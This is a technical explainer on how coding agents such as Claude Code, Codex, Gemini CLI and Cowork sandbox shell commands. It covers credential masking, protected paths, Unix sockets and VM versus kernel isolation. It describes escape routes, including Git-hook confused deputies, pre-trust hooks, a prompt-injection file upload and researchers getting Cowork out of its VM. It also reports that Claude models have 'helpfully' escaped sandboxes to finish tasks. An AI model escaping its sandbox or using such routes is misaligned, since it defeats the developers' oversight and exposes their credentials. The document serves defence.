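With the sandbox off, Claude Code applies a `Read` deny rule by recognising file commands such as `cat` and `head`, so a Node.js script can still read the denied file. With the sandbox on, Claude Code adds the file's path to the sandbox's list of denied paths, and the operating system blocks every sandboxed process from reading it.

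`denyRead` doesn't restrict Claude's built-in file tools, because the sandbox never covers them. An earlier version of makandra's note mistakenly described its home-directory rule as a limit on the `Read` tool, but the version now on makandra's site refers to the Bash tool. The University of Vermont warns its users that the most common mistake is to assume the sandbox restricts everything.

`allowRead` re-opens a path inside a blocked area. A more specific denial still applies there, so a developer can block the home directory, re-open `~/work` and keep one `.env` file in it blocked. The entry `.` means the project directory in a project's settings but `~/.claude` in the user's own settings. A developer who copies makandra's rules into the user settings would therefore re-open Claude Code's configuration and leave the project blocked.

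With the broader block, `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, users don't have to list each credential file. When the sandbox is on, this setting blocks reads of the home directory and other places that usually hold user files, such as `/home`, `/Volumes` and `/mnt`. It still allows reads of the working directories, the session's temporary directory and the parts of `~/.claude` that commands need. A downloaded repository's settings can turn the block on but not off, and while it is on, any `allowRead` entries in those settings have no effect.

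These exceptions have to be narrow. For example, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read `~/.gitconfig`, because Git needs the developer's name and settings, but it blocks `~/.git-credentials`. Some people also store a login token in `~/.gitconfig`, in the `http.extraHeader` setting. To keep sandboxed commands from reading the token, they have to add the file to `denyRead`, which overrides the exception.

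These limits don't protect against commands that run outside the sandbox. makandra stopped Claude Code from retrying commands outside the sandbox but exempts Git commands from sandboxing, because agents sometimes need to merge or rebase. Git and any program it starts can therefore read the SSH key.

### Gemini CLI's strict profiles and containers

Gemini CLI's default Seatbelt profile lets a hostile command read a key and send it out. The two strict profiles limit what a command can read, but under `strict-open` it can still send out any credential it can read.

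A profile that confines the whole Gemini CLI process also limits its built-in file tools. But Gemini CLI's login for Google's model service presumably has to remain available inside the sandbox.

A container hides more with less configuration. Google's container option mounts the workspace but leaves out the rest of the home directory. The developer can add other directories through `SANDBOX_MOUNTS`. These are read-only by default, so commands can't change the files but can still read any keys stored there.

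A container protects only what the developer leaves outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's login credentials.

### Masking a credential

Hiding a token also prevents legitimate programs from using it. Claude Code avoids this problem by masking the token. The command receives a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value in the command's requests.

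Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting takes a list of files and environment variables, each with the mode `deny` or `mask`. The `deny` mode makes a file unreadable or removes a variable from the command's environment. A `mask` entry also lists the servers that may receive the real credential. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials, so it protects only those the user includes in this setting.

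The proxy normally can't read encrypted requests, so to use masking, the user has to turn on an experimental setting, `tlsTerminate`. The proxy then decrypts each request, replaces the placeholder and re-encrypts the request for the real server. Another setting allows masking on unencrypted connections, but Anthropic advises using it only on trusted test networks.

Claude Code ignores `mask` entries in a project's settings. Otherwise, an attacker could presumably publish a repository whose settings list the attacker's server as one that should receive the token.

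Masking works the same way on Linux and macOS for environment variables, but not for files. On Linux and WSL2, a command that opens a masked file reads a copy with a placeholder in place of the credential. On macOS, the command can't read the file at all, so a program that can get its token only from that file fails. This is probably because bubblewrap can mount a substitute over the original file, while a Seatbelt rule can only allow or deny access.

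A pattern can mask only part of a value, such as the password in a database address. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code withholds the whole file or variable. The proxy substitutes the real value only in web requests, so a database driver that uses its own protocol would probably send the placeholder and fail to log in.

Tools for Amazon's cloud services use the secret key to sign each request instead of sending the key itself, so a signature made with a placeholder is wrong. Claude Code's proxy therefore signs the request again with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads and links signed in advance, and by default it rejects them.

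Masking keeps a hostile command from learning the credential, but the command can still use it. If a masked token lets its owner publish packages, a malicious dependency could publish one through the proxy while the session is open. The token should therefore have only the rights the task requires.

### A package token without SSH keys

Suppose that `~/work/app` gets its packages from a private registry at `npm.example.com`. The agent has to install packages, which requires a token, but has no reason to read the developer's SSH keys. The project's `.npmrc` file can refer to the token without containing it:

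```
registry=https://npm.example.com/
//npm.example.com/:_authToken=${NPM_TOKEN}
```

The developer then puts these settings in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories": true
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {
      "allowRead": ["~/.nvm", "~/.npm"],
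      "allowWrite": ["~/.npm"]
    },
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["npm.example.com"],
      "strictAllowlist": true,
      "tlsTerminate": {}
    },
    "credentials": {
      "envVars": [
        {
          "name": "NPM_TOKEN",
          "mode": "mask",
          "injectHosts": ["npm.example.com"]
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The file rules restore access to the Node.js installation and npm's cache, which npm also has to write to. `strictAllowlist` makes Claude Code refuse other servers without asking the user. The second and third sandbox settings stop Claude Code from running commands unsandboxed when the sandbox can't start or has blocked something.

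When the agent runs `npm install`, the token takes this route:

1. Claude Code starts npm with a placeholder in `NPM_TOKEN`.
2. npm reads `.npmrc`, puts the placeholder in its request and sends the request to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks that the request is for `npm.example.com`, inserts the real token and forwards it.
4. The registry returns the package.

If that package contains a malicious install script, the script can't read `~/.ssh` and finds only the placeholder in `NPM_TOKEN`. It could edit `.npmrc` to point npm at an attacker's registry, but the proxy would refuse the connection. Even if the developer had allowed that registry, the attacker would receive only the placeholder. The script could still make requests to the real registry, so the token should permit downloads but not publishing.

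Codex's permission profiles have no equivalent of masking. A Codex user can instead separate the step that needs the token from the agent's work, as OpenAI does in its cloud version of Codex, where secrets are available during setup and disappear before the agent starts. On the developer's machine, this takes two commands:

```
npm ci --ignore-scripts
env -u NPM_TOKEN codex
```

The first command uses the token to download the packages outside the sandbox. The `--ignore-scripts` flag stops the packages' install scripts from running there with all the developer's rights. If some packages need their scripts, the agent can then run `npm rebuild` in the sandbox, under the profile that hides the home directory. A script that has to download something will still fail because the network is closed, and the developer has to repeat the first command whenever the project needs a new private package.

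## Files and local services that act outside the sandbox

A sandbox limits the processes inside it, but programs outside it may act on what those processes write or request. Suppose that during `npm test`, a malicious dependency adds a Git hook to the workspace, which is a script that Git runs at a set moment, such as just before a commit. The `npm test` policy allows the write because the file is in `~/work/app`. When the developer next commits from an ordinary terminal, Git runs the script with all the developer's rights, including network access.

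A command can also act outside the sandbox immediately by sending a request to a background service. Docker's service, for example, usually runs as administrator, and the sandbox's limits don't apply to the work Docker does for the command.

### The confused deputy

A program in Git's or Docker's position is known as a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in the directory where it recorded usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. The operating system checked the compiler's rights and allowed the write, which destroyed the billing records.

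Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, but couldn't specify which one it was using for a particular file. Similarly, Git runs with the developer's authority but follows instructions in workspace files, and it has no way to check whether the developer or a sandboxed command wrote those files.

Hardy considered having the compiler check for sensitive file names, but then someone might have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. Each user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file couldn't direct the compiler to it. Capsicum gives FreeBSD programs something similar. But Git, code editors and Docker don't work this way on a developer's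 machine, so the vendors of coding agents use lists of sensitive names instead.

In July 2026, Pillar Security reported seven flaws that let four coding tools, including Codex and Gemini CLI, affect the machine outside their sandboxes, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

### The three directories Codex protects

Codex makes `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only inside the workspace. It has protected `.git` on Macs since August 2025, according to *linux sandbox* (2025), a page from Codex's change history.

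A comment in the code change *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root* gives the reasons for protecting the first two directories. An attacker who could write to `.git` could plant a hook that runs at the user's next commit. An attacker who could write to `.codex` could change the project's settings so that Codex's next session there has full access to the machine. In the second case, the confused deputy is Codex's own harness. The `.agents` directory can hold skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts for an agent, so Codex presumably protects it for much the same reason.

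The protection covers everything inside these directories. In some projects, `.git` is a text file that gives the location of the real Git directory. Codex then protects both the file and that directory, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

Git has to write to `.git` to record a commit. Codex's sandbox blocks those writes, so `git commit` fails and Codex has to ask for permission to run it. Claude Code protects only the hooks and the configuration file inside `.git`, so an agent can commit from within the sandbox, but a mistaken command can also damage the repository's history, which Codex's rule would prevent.

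### The four groups in Claude Code

Anthropic divides Claude Code's protected paths into four groups:

| Place | Protected files | What a write could do |
|---|---|---|
| The working directory and those above it | Settings, skills, agents, commands and hooks in `.claude`; `.mcp.json`; workflows and scheduled tasks | Grant the agent more permissions, or add a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox |
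| The working directory only | `.bashrc`, `.zshrc`, `.gitconfig`, `.vscode`, `.idea`, and the hooks and configuration in `.git` | Make the developer's shell, editor or Git run an attacker's code |
| The top level of the working directory | `HEAD`, `objects`, `refs` and `config`, and in some cases `hooks` | Make Git treat the directory itself as a repository and load planted settings |
| The user's own Claude Code files | Most of `~/.claude`, plus `~/.claude.json` and the stored login | Change Claude Code's behaviour in every project |

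The hooks in the first row are commands that Claude Code itself runs at set moments. Like MCP servers, they run with the developer's full access.

A sandboxed command normally can't write to the home directory, so the fourth group matters mostly when a developer starts Claude Code there or has allowed writes to it. Some settings that weaken the sandbox take effect only from the user's own settings files, not from a project's. A command that could edit the user's files could therefore turn off the file limits for every project.

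Users can't exempt individual protected paths. They can only turn off all file limits with `filesystem.disabled`, which leaves the network limits in place. But Anthropic warns that a command could then change a shell startup file or Claude Code's settings to widen its own access on the next run, so the network limits depend partly on the file limits.

### Merges that fail

These protections can also block ordinary work. Suppose a colleague updates a file in `.claude/skills`, and the developer asks Claude to merge the colleague's branch. Git has to replace the old file with the new one, but the sandbox doesn't allow it, so the merge stops with the error "unable to unlink old". `git checkout` can fail the same way when the two branches have different versions of a protected file.

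Claude may then offer to repeat the command outside the sandbox, or the developer can run it in another terminal. Either way, Git writes the branch's version of a file that the sandbox was protecting. If the branch comes from a stranger, the developer should read the changes to such files before merging.

The third group can also interfere with an ordinary build. If a sandboxed build on Linux puts its output in a new top-level directory called `objects`, Claude Code's clean-up deletes the directory.

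### Files that no list can cover

Hardy's objection to lists of names applies to these lists too, and Codex's history supports it. The developers protected `.git` first and added `.codex` later. OpenAI's *Commit Graph* (2026) records that the Windows sandbox still lacked the protections for `.codex` and `.agents` after the Mac and Linux sandboxes had them. A developer noticed the omission while writing the documentation. According to OpenAI's *linux sandbox* (2026), the developers closed another gap in March 2026 that had let a command create `.codex` in a project that didn't have one.

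The two vendors also disagree about what belongs on the list. Claude Code protects the settings directories of two families of code editors, `.vscode` and `.idea`, and Codex's standard list includes neither. A directory called `.devcontainer`, which describes a container for an editor to build, is on neither vendor's standard list. OpenAI shows how to make it read-only in a custom profile:

```
[permissions.project-edit.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
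"." = "write"
".devcontainer" = "read"
```

In Claude Code, a user can add the directory to `denyWrite`.

A longer list still couldn't include the files the agent needs to edit. The developer will eventually run the project's source code, its tests and the scripts in `package.json`, perhaps in an ordinary terminal. For this reason, OpenAI tells users to treat writes to scripts, build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive, but a coding agent that couldn't change any of them would be of little use.

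The lists are still useful because they cover many files that a developer would probably overlook. For instance, edits to Git hooks don't appear among the changes a developer reviews before committing, while an edit to `package.json` normally does. Editors and shells also load their settings automatically, so the new code may run without the developer choosing to run it.

Installed packages are harder to deal with. Most projects tell Git to ignore `node_modules`, so a change there doesn't appear in a review, but `npm test` runs code from that directory. A developer who suspects that a sandboxed command has altered a package can reinstall everything with `npm ci`, which deletes `node_modules` first. The developer is safer always running the project's commands in a sandbox or container, even those typed by hand.

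### Unix sockets, Docker and WSL2

Codex's default sandbox keeps commands from contacting background services through Unix sockets. If a user turns on network access with Codex's proxy, the sockets stay blocked until the user allows individual ones by path. OpenAI calls this option an escape hatch for tools such as Docker and advises using it sparingly.

By default, Claude Code uses Seatbelt to block these connections on a Mac. On Linux, it needs an optional seccomp filter to block them. Without the filter, a sandboxed command can connect to any socket that is visible in its file system and open to the developer's account. Claude Code still starts if the filter is missing, but the Dependencies tab of its `/sandbox` panel shows that it is missing.

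Anthropic warns that giving a sandbox access to Docker's socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, effectively grants access to the host system. Docker runs with its own permissions and can start containers that include files from anywhere on the machine. A developer might allow access to the socket so that an agent can start a test database, but every dependency that runs during `npm test` could then use it too.

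A narrower choice is to let only `docker compose` commands run outside the sandbox, with the usual approval. But `docker compose` takes its instructions from a file that is normally in the workspace, where the agent can edit it, so approving the command without reading that file would recreate the problem.

Another common socket belongs to `ssh-agent`, a program that keeps SSH keys in memory and uses them to log in on behalf of other programs. A command that can reach the socket can't read the keys, but it can log in as the developer to any server it has a route to. According to Anthropic, Git can still connect over SSH from Claude Code's Linux sandbox with the socket blocked, as long as the key is readable as a file. Sandboxed commands could then copy the key, whereas `ssh-agent` would only let them use it.

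WSL2 also uses a Unix socket when a Linux program starts a Windows program such as PowerShell. WSL passes the request through the socket to Windows, which runs the program outside the Linux sandbox. Bubblewrap's read-only view of the Windows drive doesn't apply to that program, so it can change the developer's Windows files.

Claude Code's seccomp filter blocks that socket, so it also prevents these launches. To allow them, a user has to set `allowAllUnixSockets`, which opens every other Unix socket too, including Docker's. There is probably no narrower setting because a seccomp filter can't read the path of the socket a program is connecting to. If only one task needs a Windows program, it is safer for the developer to run that step by hand.

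### Apple Events

Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events by default. Setting `allowAppleEvents` makes `open` and `osascript` work on a Mac, but Anthropic says it "removes code-execution isolation". A sandboxed command can then start any other application outside the sandbox, without a prompt. It can also send scripts to running applications. macOS prompts the user for consent before one application controls another this way, but it saves the answer, so a developer who once let the terminal control an application may not see another prompt.

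Claude Code ignores this setting when it appears in a project's files, so a downloaded repository can't turn it on. Many developers want it only so that a tool can open a login page in the browser. They can often do without it by logging in from an ordinary terminal before starting the agent.

### Servers on localhost

Developers often run databases, debuggers and unfinished web applications on their own machines without a password, because they expect only local programs to connect. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can't connect directly to these servers.

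On a Mac, `allowLocalBinding` lifts this limit for every local port. A command could then use a debugger that requires no login to run code outside the sandbox. The setting also lets a command start its own server, and other machines can connect to that server if it listens on more than the local address.

A request can also reach a local server through the harness's proxy. If a developer allows `example.com`, whoever controls that domain could point it at an address on the developer's machine. Claude Code's proxy therefore looks up each allowed name and refuses the connection if it resolves only to local addresses. Claude Code added this check in version 2.1.284. Before that, the proxy connected to whatever address it found for the name. The check also covers `169.254.169.254`, where cloud servers can often obtain credentials.

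Codex has a similar check, but it also refuses names that lead to private addresses, such as those of servers on a company's internal network. Claude Code permits these names if the user has allowed them. OpenAI describes the Codex check as a best effort, because the address could change between the check and the connection. Codex could rule this out only by connecting to the exact address it had checked.

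When a test needs one local web server, the user can allow its exact address and port in Claude Code:

```
"allowedDomains": ["myapp.test", "127.0.0.1:8080"]
```

This works only for programs that use the proxy. If the user leaves out the port, the entry allows access to every service at that address. An entry for `localhost` does the same, on Linux too, because the proxy runs outside the command's private network.

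### Settings read before the user gives consent

Protected paths keep a sandboxed command from changing the harness's settings, but a repository can already contain harmful settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let a repository run code before the user had agreed to anything.

In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review someone's proposed change and started Claude Code in it. Claude Code read the repository's settings at startup and ran a hook defined there before it showed the question "Do you trust this folder?". No model was involved, and neither a permission prompt nor the sandbox could have stopped it, since hooks run outside the sandbox. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed input before the user had decided to trust the folder.

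Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the trust prompt before it interprets or runs anything from the project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting local connections with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

The repair leaves the decision to the user, who must make it before Claude Code has examined the project. Claude Code limits the harm from a wrong answer by ignoring certain settings in project files, such as those that allow Apple Events or turn off file limits. Since version 2.1.285, a project also can't re-enable unsandboxed retries if the developer has turned them off in the user settings. But unless an administrator or a command-line setting has locked the sandbox, a trusted project can still specify commands to run outside it, so it makes sense to read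 an unfamiliar repository's `.claude` directory before accepting the prompt.

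## Claude Cowork and the choice between a shared kernel and a virtual machine

Anthropic isolates Claude's shell commands differently across its products. *Security and data handling*, an Anthropic page for US government agencies, describes two approaches within a single desktop application. Cowork, the agent for general office work, runs commands inside a local virtual machine. Claude Code runs them on the computer itself, with an operating-system sandbox on macOS and Linux but no sandbox on Windows.

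Seatbelt, Landlock, bubblewrap and Windows tokens all depend on the host's kernel to enforce their rules, so one serious bug in that kernel can defeat them all. A virtual machine puts a second kernel between the command and the host. Neither approach protects files that the command already has access to.

### From the command to the host's kernel

When a malicious dependency running under bubblewrap tries to overwrite `~/.zshrc`, its system call goes straight to the host's kernel, which rejects it. But the dependency can still try other system calls in search of a bug. Linux has about 350 system calls, and the kernel code that handles them has complete control of the machine, so a command that takes over this code can ignore its sandbox.

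In a virtual machine, the same call goes to the guest's kernel, and the developer's `~/.zshrc` isn't there unless someone has shared it. An attacker who takes over the guest's kernel controls only the simulated computer. To reach the host, the attacker needs a second bug, either in the hypervisor or in the simulated devices that connect the guest to the disk and network.

The code that enforces this second boundary can be fairly small. Firecracker, Amazon's program for running minimal virtual machines, has about 50,000 lines, according to The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020). But it relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, so the isolation still depends on part of the host's kernel.

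Google's gVisor sits between the two designs. It is a kernel written as an ordinary program, with no guest operating system to start. When a command makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and passes it to a process called the Sentry, which handles most calls itself. The Sentry opens host files through another process, the Gofer, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still can't open them directly. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) found that the Sentry supported 237 system calls for programs but needed only 53 from the host.

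gVisor's default mode works without the processor's virtualization features, according to Northflank's *Cloud Hypervisor vs gVisor*. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service. It runs Linux programs on Linux hosts, so it can't confine a Mac developer's native tools.

### Why Cowork got a virtual machine

Anthropic explains the choice mainly by who uses each product. Claude Code's typical user is a developer who can read shell commands and installs strangers' packages with `npm install` several times a week. That user can reasonably decide whether a command should run outside the sandbox.

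Cowork's typical user is an office worker who can't judge whether a shell command is safe to approve. Anthropic's example is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current directory and its subdirectories. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary for Cowork that was "absolute and always-on", with no exceptions for the user to judge.

This is a good argument against exceptions, but it doesn't by itself justify a virtual machine, since a process sandbox can refuse exceptions too. The virtual machine probably makes refusing them more practical, because a command inside it can install software and change system files without touching the host, so fewer tasks need an exception. The virtual machine also gives Anthropic the same Linux system on Mac and Windows computers.

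A developer would lose more from moving to a virtual machine, because the agent could no longer use the compilers, settings and running services on the developer's own machine. OpenAI found much the same problem when it considered Windows Sandbox for Codex.

### Protections outside the guest's kernel

The first version of Cowork used Apple's Virtualization framework on Macs, and the corresponding Windows service, to run a virtual machine. This guest could access only the folder the user had selected and a `.claude` folder on the host. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, where the operating system stores passwords. The guest received only a session token with reduced rights, which Anthropic could revoke without cancelling the user's own login.

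Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in this design. Two of them operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would keep working even if the agent gained administrator rights in the virtual machine. One must be the hypervisor boundary, which keeps unshared folders out of reach. The other is probably the filtering of outgoing connections on the host, which the security company Pluto Security describes. Anthropic kept the remaining four mechanisms minimal because these two provide most of the isolation.

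After hidden instructions made Claude upload a user's files with an attacker's account key, Anthropic added a proxy inside the guest that checks requests to its service and passes only those that carry the session's own token. The proxy has to run in the guest because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers. An agent with administrator rights in the guest could presumably tamper with the proxy, so it is a weaker protection than the two on the host.

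### Moving the agent loop to the host

At first, Cowork ran its whole harness inside the virtual machine as an ordinary Linux user. It therefore had no equivalent of Claude Code's outer process, which can run a command outside the sandbox.

Cowork originally ran its agent loop, the part that calls the model and handles its requests, inside the virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't respond at all. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and left code execution in the guest. Claude can now reply when the virtual machine is down and help the user find the fault.

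Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. They were harder to audit there, and updates to the virtual machine could break their dependencies. Some also had to work with programs on the host, such as databases.

Anthropic says moving the agent loop had minimal security impact, because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. The virtual machine does confine shell commands, but Cowork's tools for reading and editing files now run on the host, where the application's checks have to keep them inside the connected folders. A mistake in those checks could expose the rest of the disk. For example, a symbolic link in a connected folder can point to a file elsewhere, so the application has to follow the link before it checks the path. Local MCP servers also run outside the virtual machine, with the user's rights.

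The new layout resembles Claude Code's, with the harness outside the isolated environment and the commands inside it, but Cowork handles failure more strictly. If the virtual machine fails, shell commands return "workspace unavailable" until it recovers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Claude Code by default runs commands unsandboxed when its sandbox can't start.

### Start-up failures and speed

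Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists two start-up problems on Windows. The background service that runs the virtual machine may be missing or stopped, for instance because the user ran an older installer. The download of the virtual machine's disk image can also fail if Windows saves new content on a different drive. App updates often include a new image, so in the government version, the virtual machine may no longer start after an update if the agency blocks Anthropic's download server.

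Starting a virtual machine also takes longer than starting a sandboxed process. Emeni (2026), in *Firecracker vs gVisor*, reports that a Firecracker machine starts in about 125 milliseconds, while Wang and Zheng measured 5 milliseconds for Sandlock. These figures come from different systems, and a Firecracker machine is deliberately minimal. Anthropic lists "Full VM boot" as Cowork's drawback but doesn't give a time. A harness that keeps one machine running for a whole session incurs the delay only once, so a delay of this size is a weak reason to avoid virtual machines.

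The tests by Anjali and colleagues are still a useful guide to speed after start-up, though both gVisor and Firecracker have changed since 2020. All the designs did pure computation at about the same speed. A network round trip took 146 microseconds from an ordinary process, 149 from a Linux container, 319 from gVisor and 371 from Firecracker. gVisor was slowest at allocating memory in small pieces, and it moved only 0.8 gigabits per second over a 10-gigabit connection. These designs might slow down a test suite that makes thousands of small requests, but they would hardly affect a long calculation.

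### What company security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch for attacks. This software can observe a sandboxed process like any other, but Cowork's virtual machine appears on the host as a single process, and the software can't inspect what happens inside it.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork but acknowledges that reading them afterwards doesn't replace live monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* still said that audit logs didn't capture Cowork activity. Since late August, Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve full session transcripts through a separate interface, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026).

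Anthropic has since moved most Cowork sessions from the user's computer to its own servers. It announced web and mobile versions on 7 July 2026, and new sessions now run on the servers by default, although Harmonic Security reports that running sessions there is off by default for Enterprise customers. Local virtual machines remain in existing desktop installations and the government version.

A cloud session can't attack the user's kernel directly and doesn't depend on a virtual machine starting on the user's laptop. It reaches local files only through the desktop application, and only in folders that the user has connected. But Anthropic's servers process the contents of those files, and the user's company can't monitor the session with its EDR software.

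### How much host kernel code each design uses

The main security argument for a virtual machine is that it exposes less of the host's kernel. Anjali and colleagues tested this by running four simple workloads (computation, networking, memory and file writing) for ten minutes each. They recorded which of the Linux kernel's 806,318 lines of code ran at least once.

| Design | System calls the host accepts | Host kernel lines run |
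|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | All of about 350 | 63,163 |
| Linux container | All except 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

The container is the closest of these to a bubblewrap sandbox, because it also uses namespaces on a shared kernel. gVisor and Firecracker accept far fewer system calls, yet both ran more kernel code than a process with no isolation. Much of the extra code, such as additional checks, was in functions that ordinary processes also use. Firecracker also needed the kernel's virtualization code.

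These counts cover only the code that harmless programs happened to run, so they don't show that an unconfined process is the safest choice. An attacker can deliberately look for rarely used code. An ordinary process can make any system call, while a program that has taken over Firecracker can make only 36 of them. Anjali and colleagues warn that a short list of allowed calls improves security only if it also keeps attackers away from the code likely to contain bugs. They say that their small test programs give only a hint about security, and they didn't test Seatbelt or the hypervisors that Cowork uses on Macs and Windows.

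### Kernel and hypervisor flaws in 2026

A Linux flaw called Copy Fail shows the danger of sharing a kernel. An ordinary program could write four bytes of its choice into the kernel's in-memory copy of any file it could read, and use this to gain administrator rights, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). The flaw had been in the kernel since 2017.

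The `npm test` policy allows commands to read almost everything, so an attacker would have had many files to choose from. Making those files read-only wouldn't have helped, because the attack only needed to read them.

A seccomp filter could have helped block the attack, which used AF_ALG, a type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption code. The security company Bugcrowd advised that machines already blocking AF_ALG could be patched on their normal schedule. Codex's default filter on Linux blocks every new socket except Unix sockets, so it should have stopped this attack. Bubblewrap without such a filter probably wouldn't have stopped it.

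Bugcrowd lists Firecracker and gVisor as unaffected because they don't share the host's kernel. A Linux guest may still have the flaw in its own kernel, but exploiting it gives the attacker control of only the guest.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* links to announcements of at least four more flaws, or groups of flaws, that, like Copy Fail, let a program gain administrator privileges.

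Hypervisors had serious flaws too. *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that in July Google paid $250,000 for a bug in KVM, later named Januscape. The bug let a guest gain administrator rights on the host. It affected Intel and AMD processors, and the fix added a single line. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported another KVM escape, Zapscape, which works only if the attacker already controls the guest's kernel and the host lets guests run their own virtual machines.

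Neither KVM bug applies to Cowork on a Mac or on Windows, where it uses Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors. But a virtual machine isn't an absolute barrier. In July, SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported that researchers had got Cowork's agent out of its local virtual machine on a Mac.

By May 2026, Anthropic had found the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor dependable across its products, but the proxy it had written to filter Cowork's connections had let files out. Anthropic concludes that companies should be wary of custom components, because standard ones have survived far more attacks.

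This is useful evidence about where a vendor's mistakes are likely to be. It's weaker evidence that the standard parts are sound, since an attacker who can upload files through a permitted server has no reason to attack a hypervisor. Anthropic also fixed the proxy with another custom component.

### Models that write exploits

The 2020 study was done before AI models became as good at attacking software as they are now. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It separates finding a flaw from developing an exploit, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

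Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. One of the benchmarks that contributed most, ExploitGym, includes real flaws in the Linux kernel, but it turns off the standard protections that make them harder to exploit. Epoch AI considers the newer Mythos 5 modestly better.

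The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. Organisations reported many more serious vulnerabilities after Mythos Preview's release, but they were also spending much more to find them. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models were already good at this work. A researcher found Copy Fail using AI-assisted analysis, and Bugcrowd puts the scanning time at about an hour.

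For a process sandbox, better exploit development may be the more worrying part. Linux kernel developers committed the fix for Copy Fail on 1 April 2026, and the public learned of the flaw on 29 April. A working exploit was available within 24 hours of that, according to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*. A developer's laptop might not get the fixed kernel for days or weeks. During that time, an attacker who can turn a published fix into an exploit doesn't need to discover a new flaw.

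The attack could come from a malicious package or from the agent itself. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, which shows that a model may try to get out without an attacker's instructions. Anthropic doesn't say how the models escaped, so this isn't evidence that they attacked a kernel.

The same skills can be used against a hypervisor, and they also help defenders find and repair bugs. But an attacker must still break through the guest's kernel first, and the layer behind it normally accepts fewer kinds of request. If exploits become easier to develop, that extra layer will matter more to anyone running unfamiliar code.

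### Shared folders and a second layer

A virtual machine protects only what stays outside it. In the government version of Cowork, connecting a folder gives the guest access to everything in it, and changes go directly to the files on disk. If a user connects a folder of tax returns and bank statements, a hostile command can read all of them without attacking any kernel, and can send them out if the network rules allow a suitable destination.

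Cowork's design includes read-only access and a mode that allows writing but not deletion. These limit damage to the files, but the agent can still read any secrets in them. For a developer, sharing the whole home directory instead of one project is a mistake for the same reason. Even when only one project is shared, an attack can reach the host, for instance through a Git hook planted in that project.

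A process sandbox with narrow read rules and an up-to-date kernel is a reasonable choice for everyday work on a familiar project. It starts quickly, works with the developer's own tools and stops many ordinary mistakes. When an agent runs a stranger's code unattended, a virtual machine that contains only the project and no long-lived credentials is safer, though it takes more effort to set up.

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says a dedicated virtual machine provides the strongest separation among Claude Code's options. One product it recommends, Docker Sandboxes, gives each small virtual machine its own Docker service, so an agent can start a test database without access to the host's Docker socket.

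Developers can also run Claude Code's process sandbox inside the virtual machine. The inner sandbox can block network access for a single test run or keep `.git/hooks` read-only. An attacker who uses a kernel bug to bypass those rules still has to escape the virtual machine.

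## What Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI enforce by default

Codex CLI sandboxes the model's shell commands by default. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone enables it. Gemini CLI runs in a sandbox only if a flag or setting enables it, and its default profile on macOS still allows network access. All three tools have a way to run commands outside the sandbox, but they differ in who must approve this.

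### The three tools as installed

For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the rows on reading, writing and the network apply only once the user has turned the sandbox on.

| | Codex CLI | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and date | 2026 documentation, written for 0.138.0 or later | 2026 documentation, up to at least 2.1.285 | 2026 documentation; 0.64.0 in October 2026 |
| Sandbox as installed | On | Off | Off for the whole process; Google gives no default for single tools |
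| Coverage | Shell commands and Codex's own file operations | Shell commands | Whole process or single tools |
| Reading | Nearly everything | Nearly everything | Nearly everything (macOS) |
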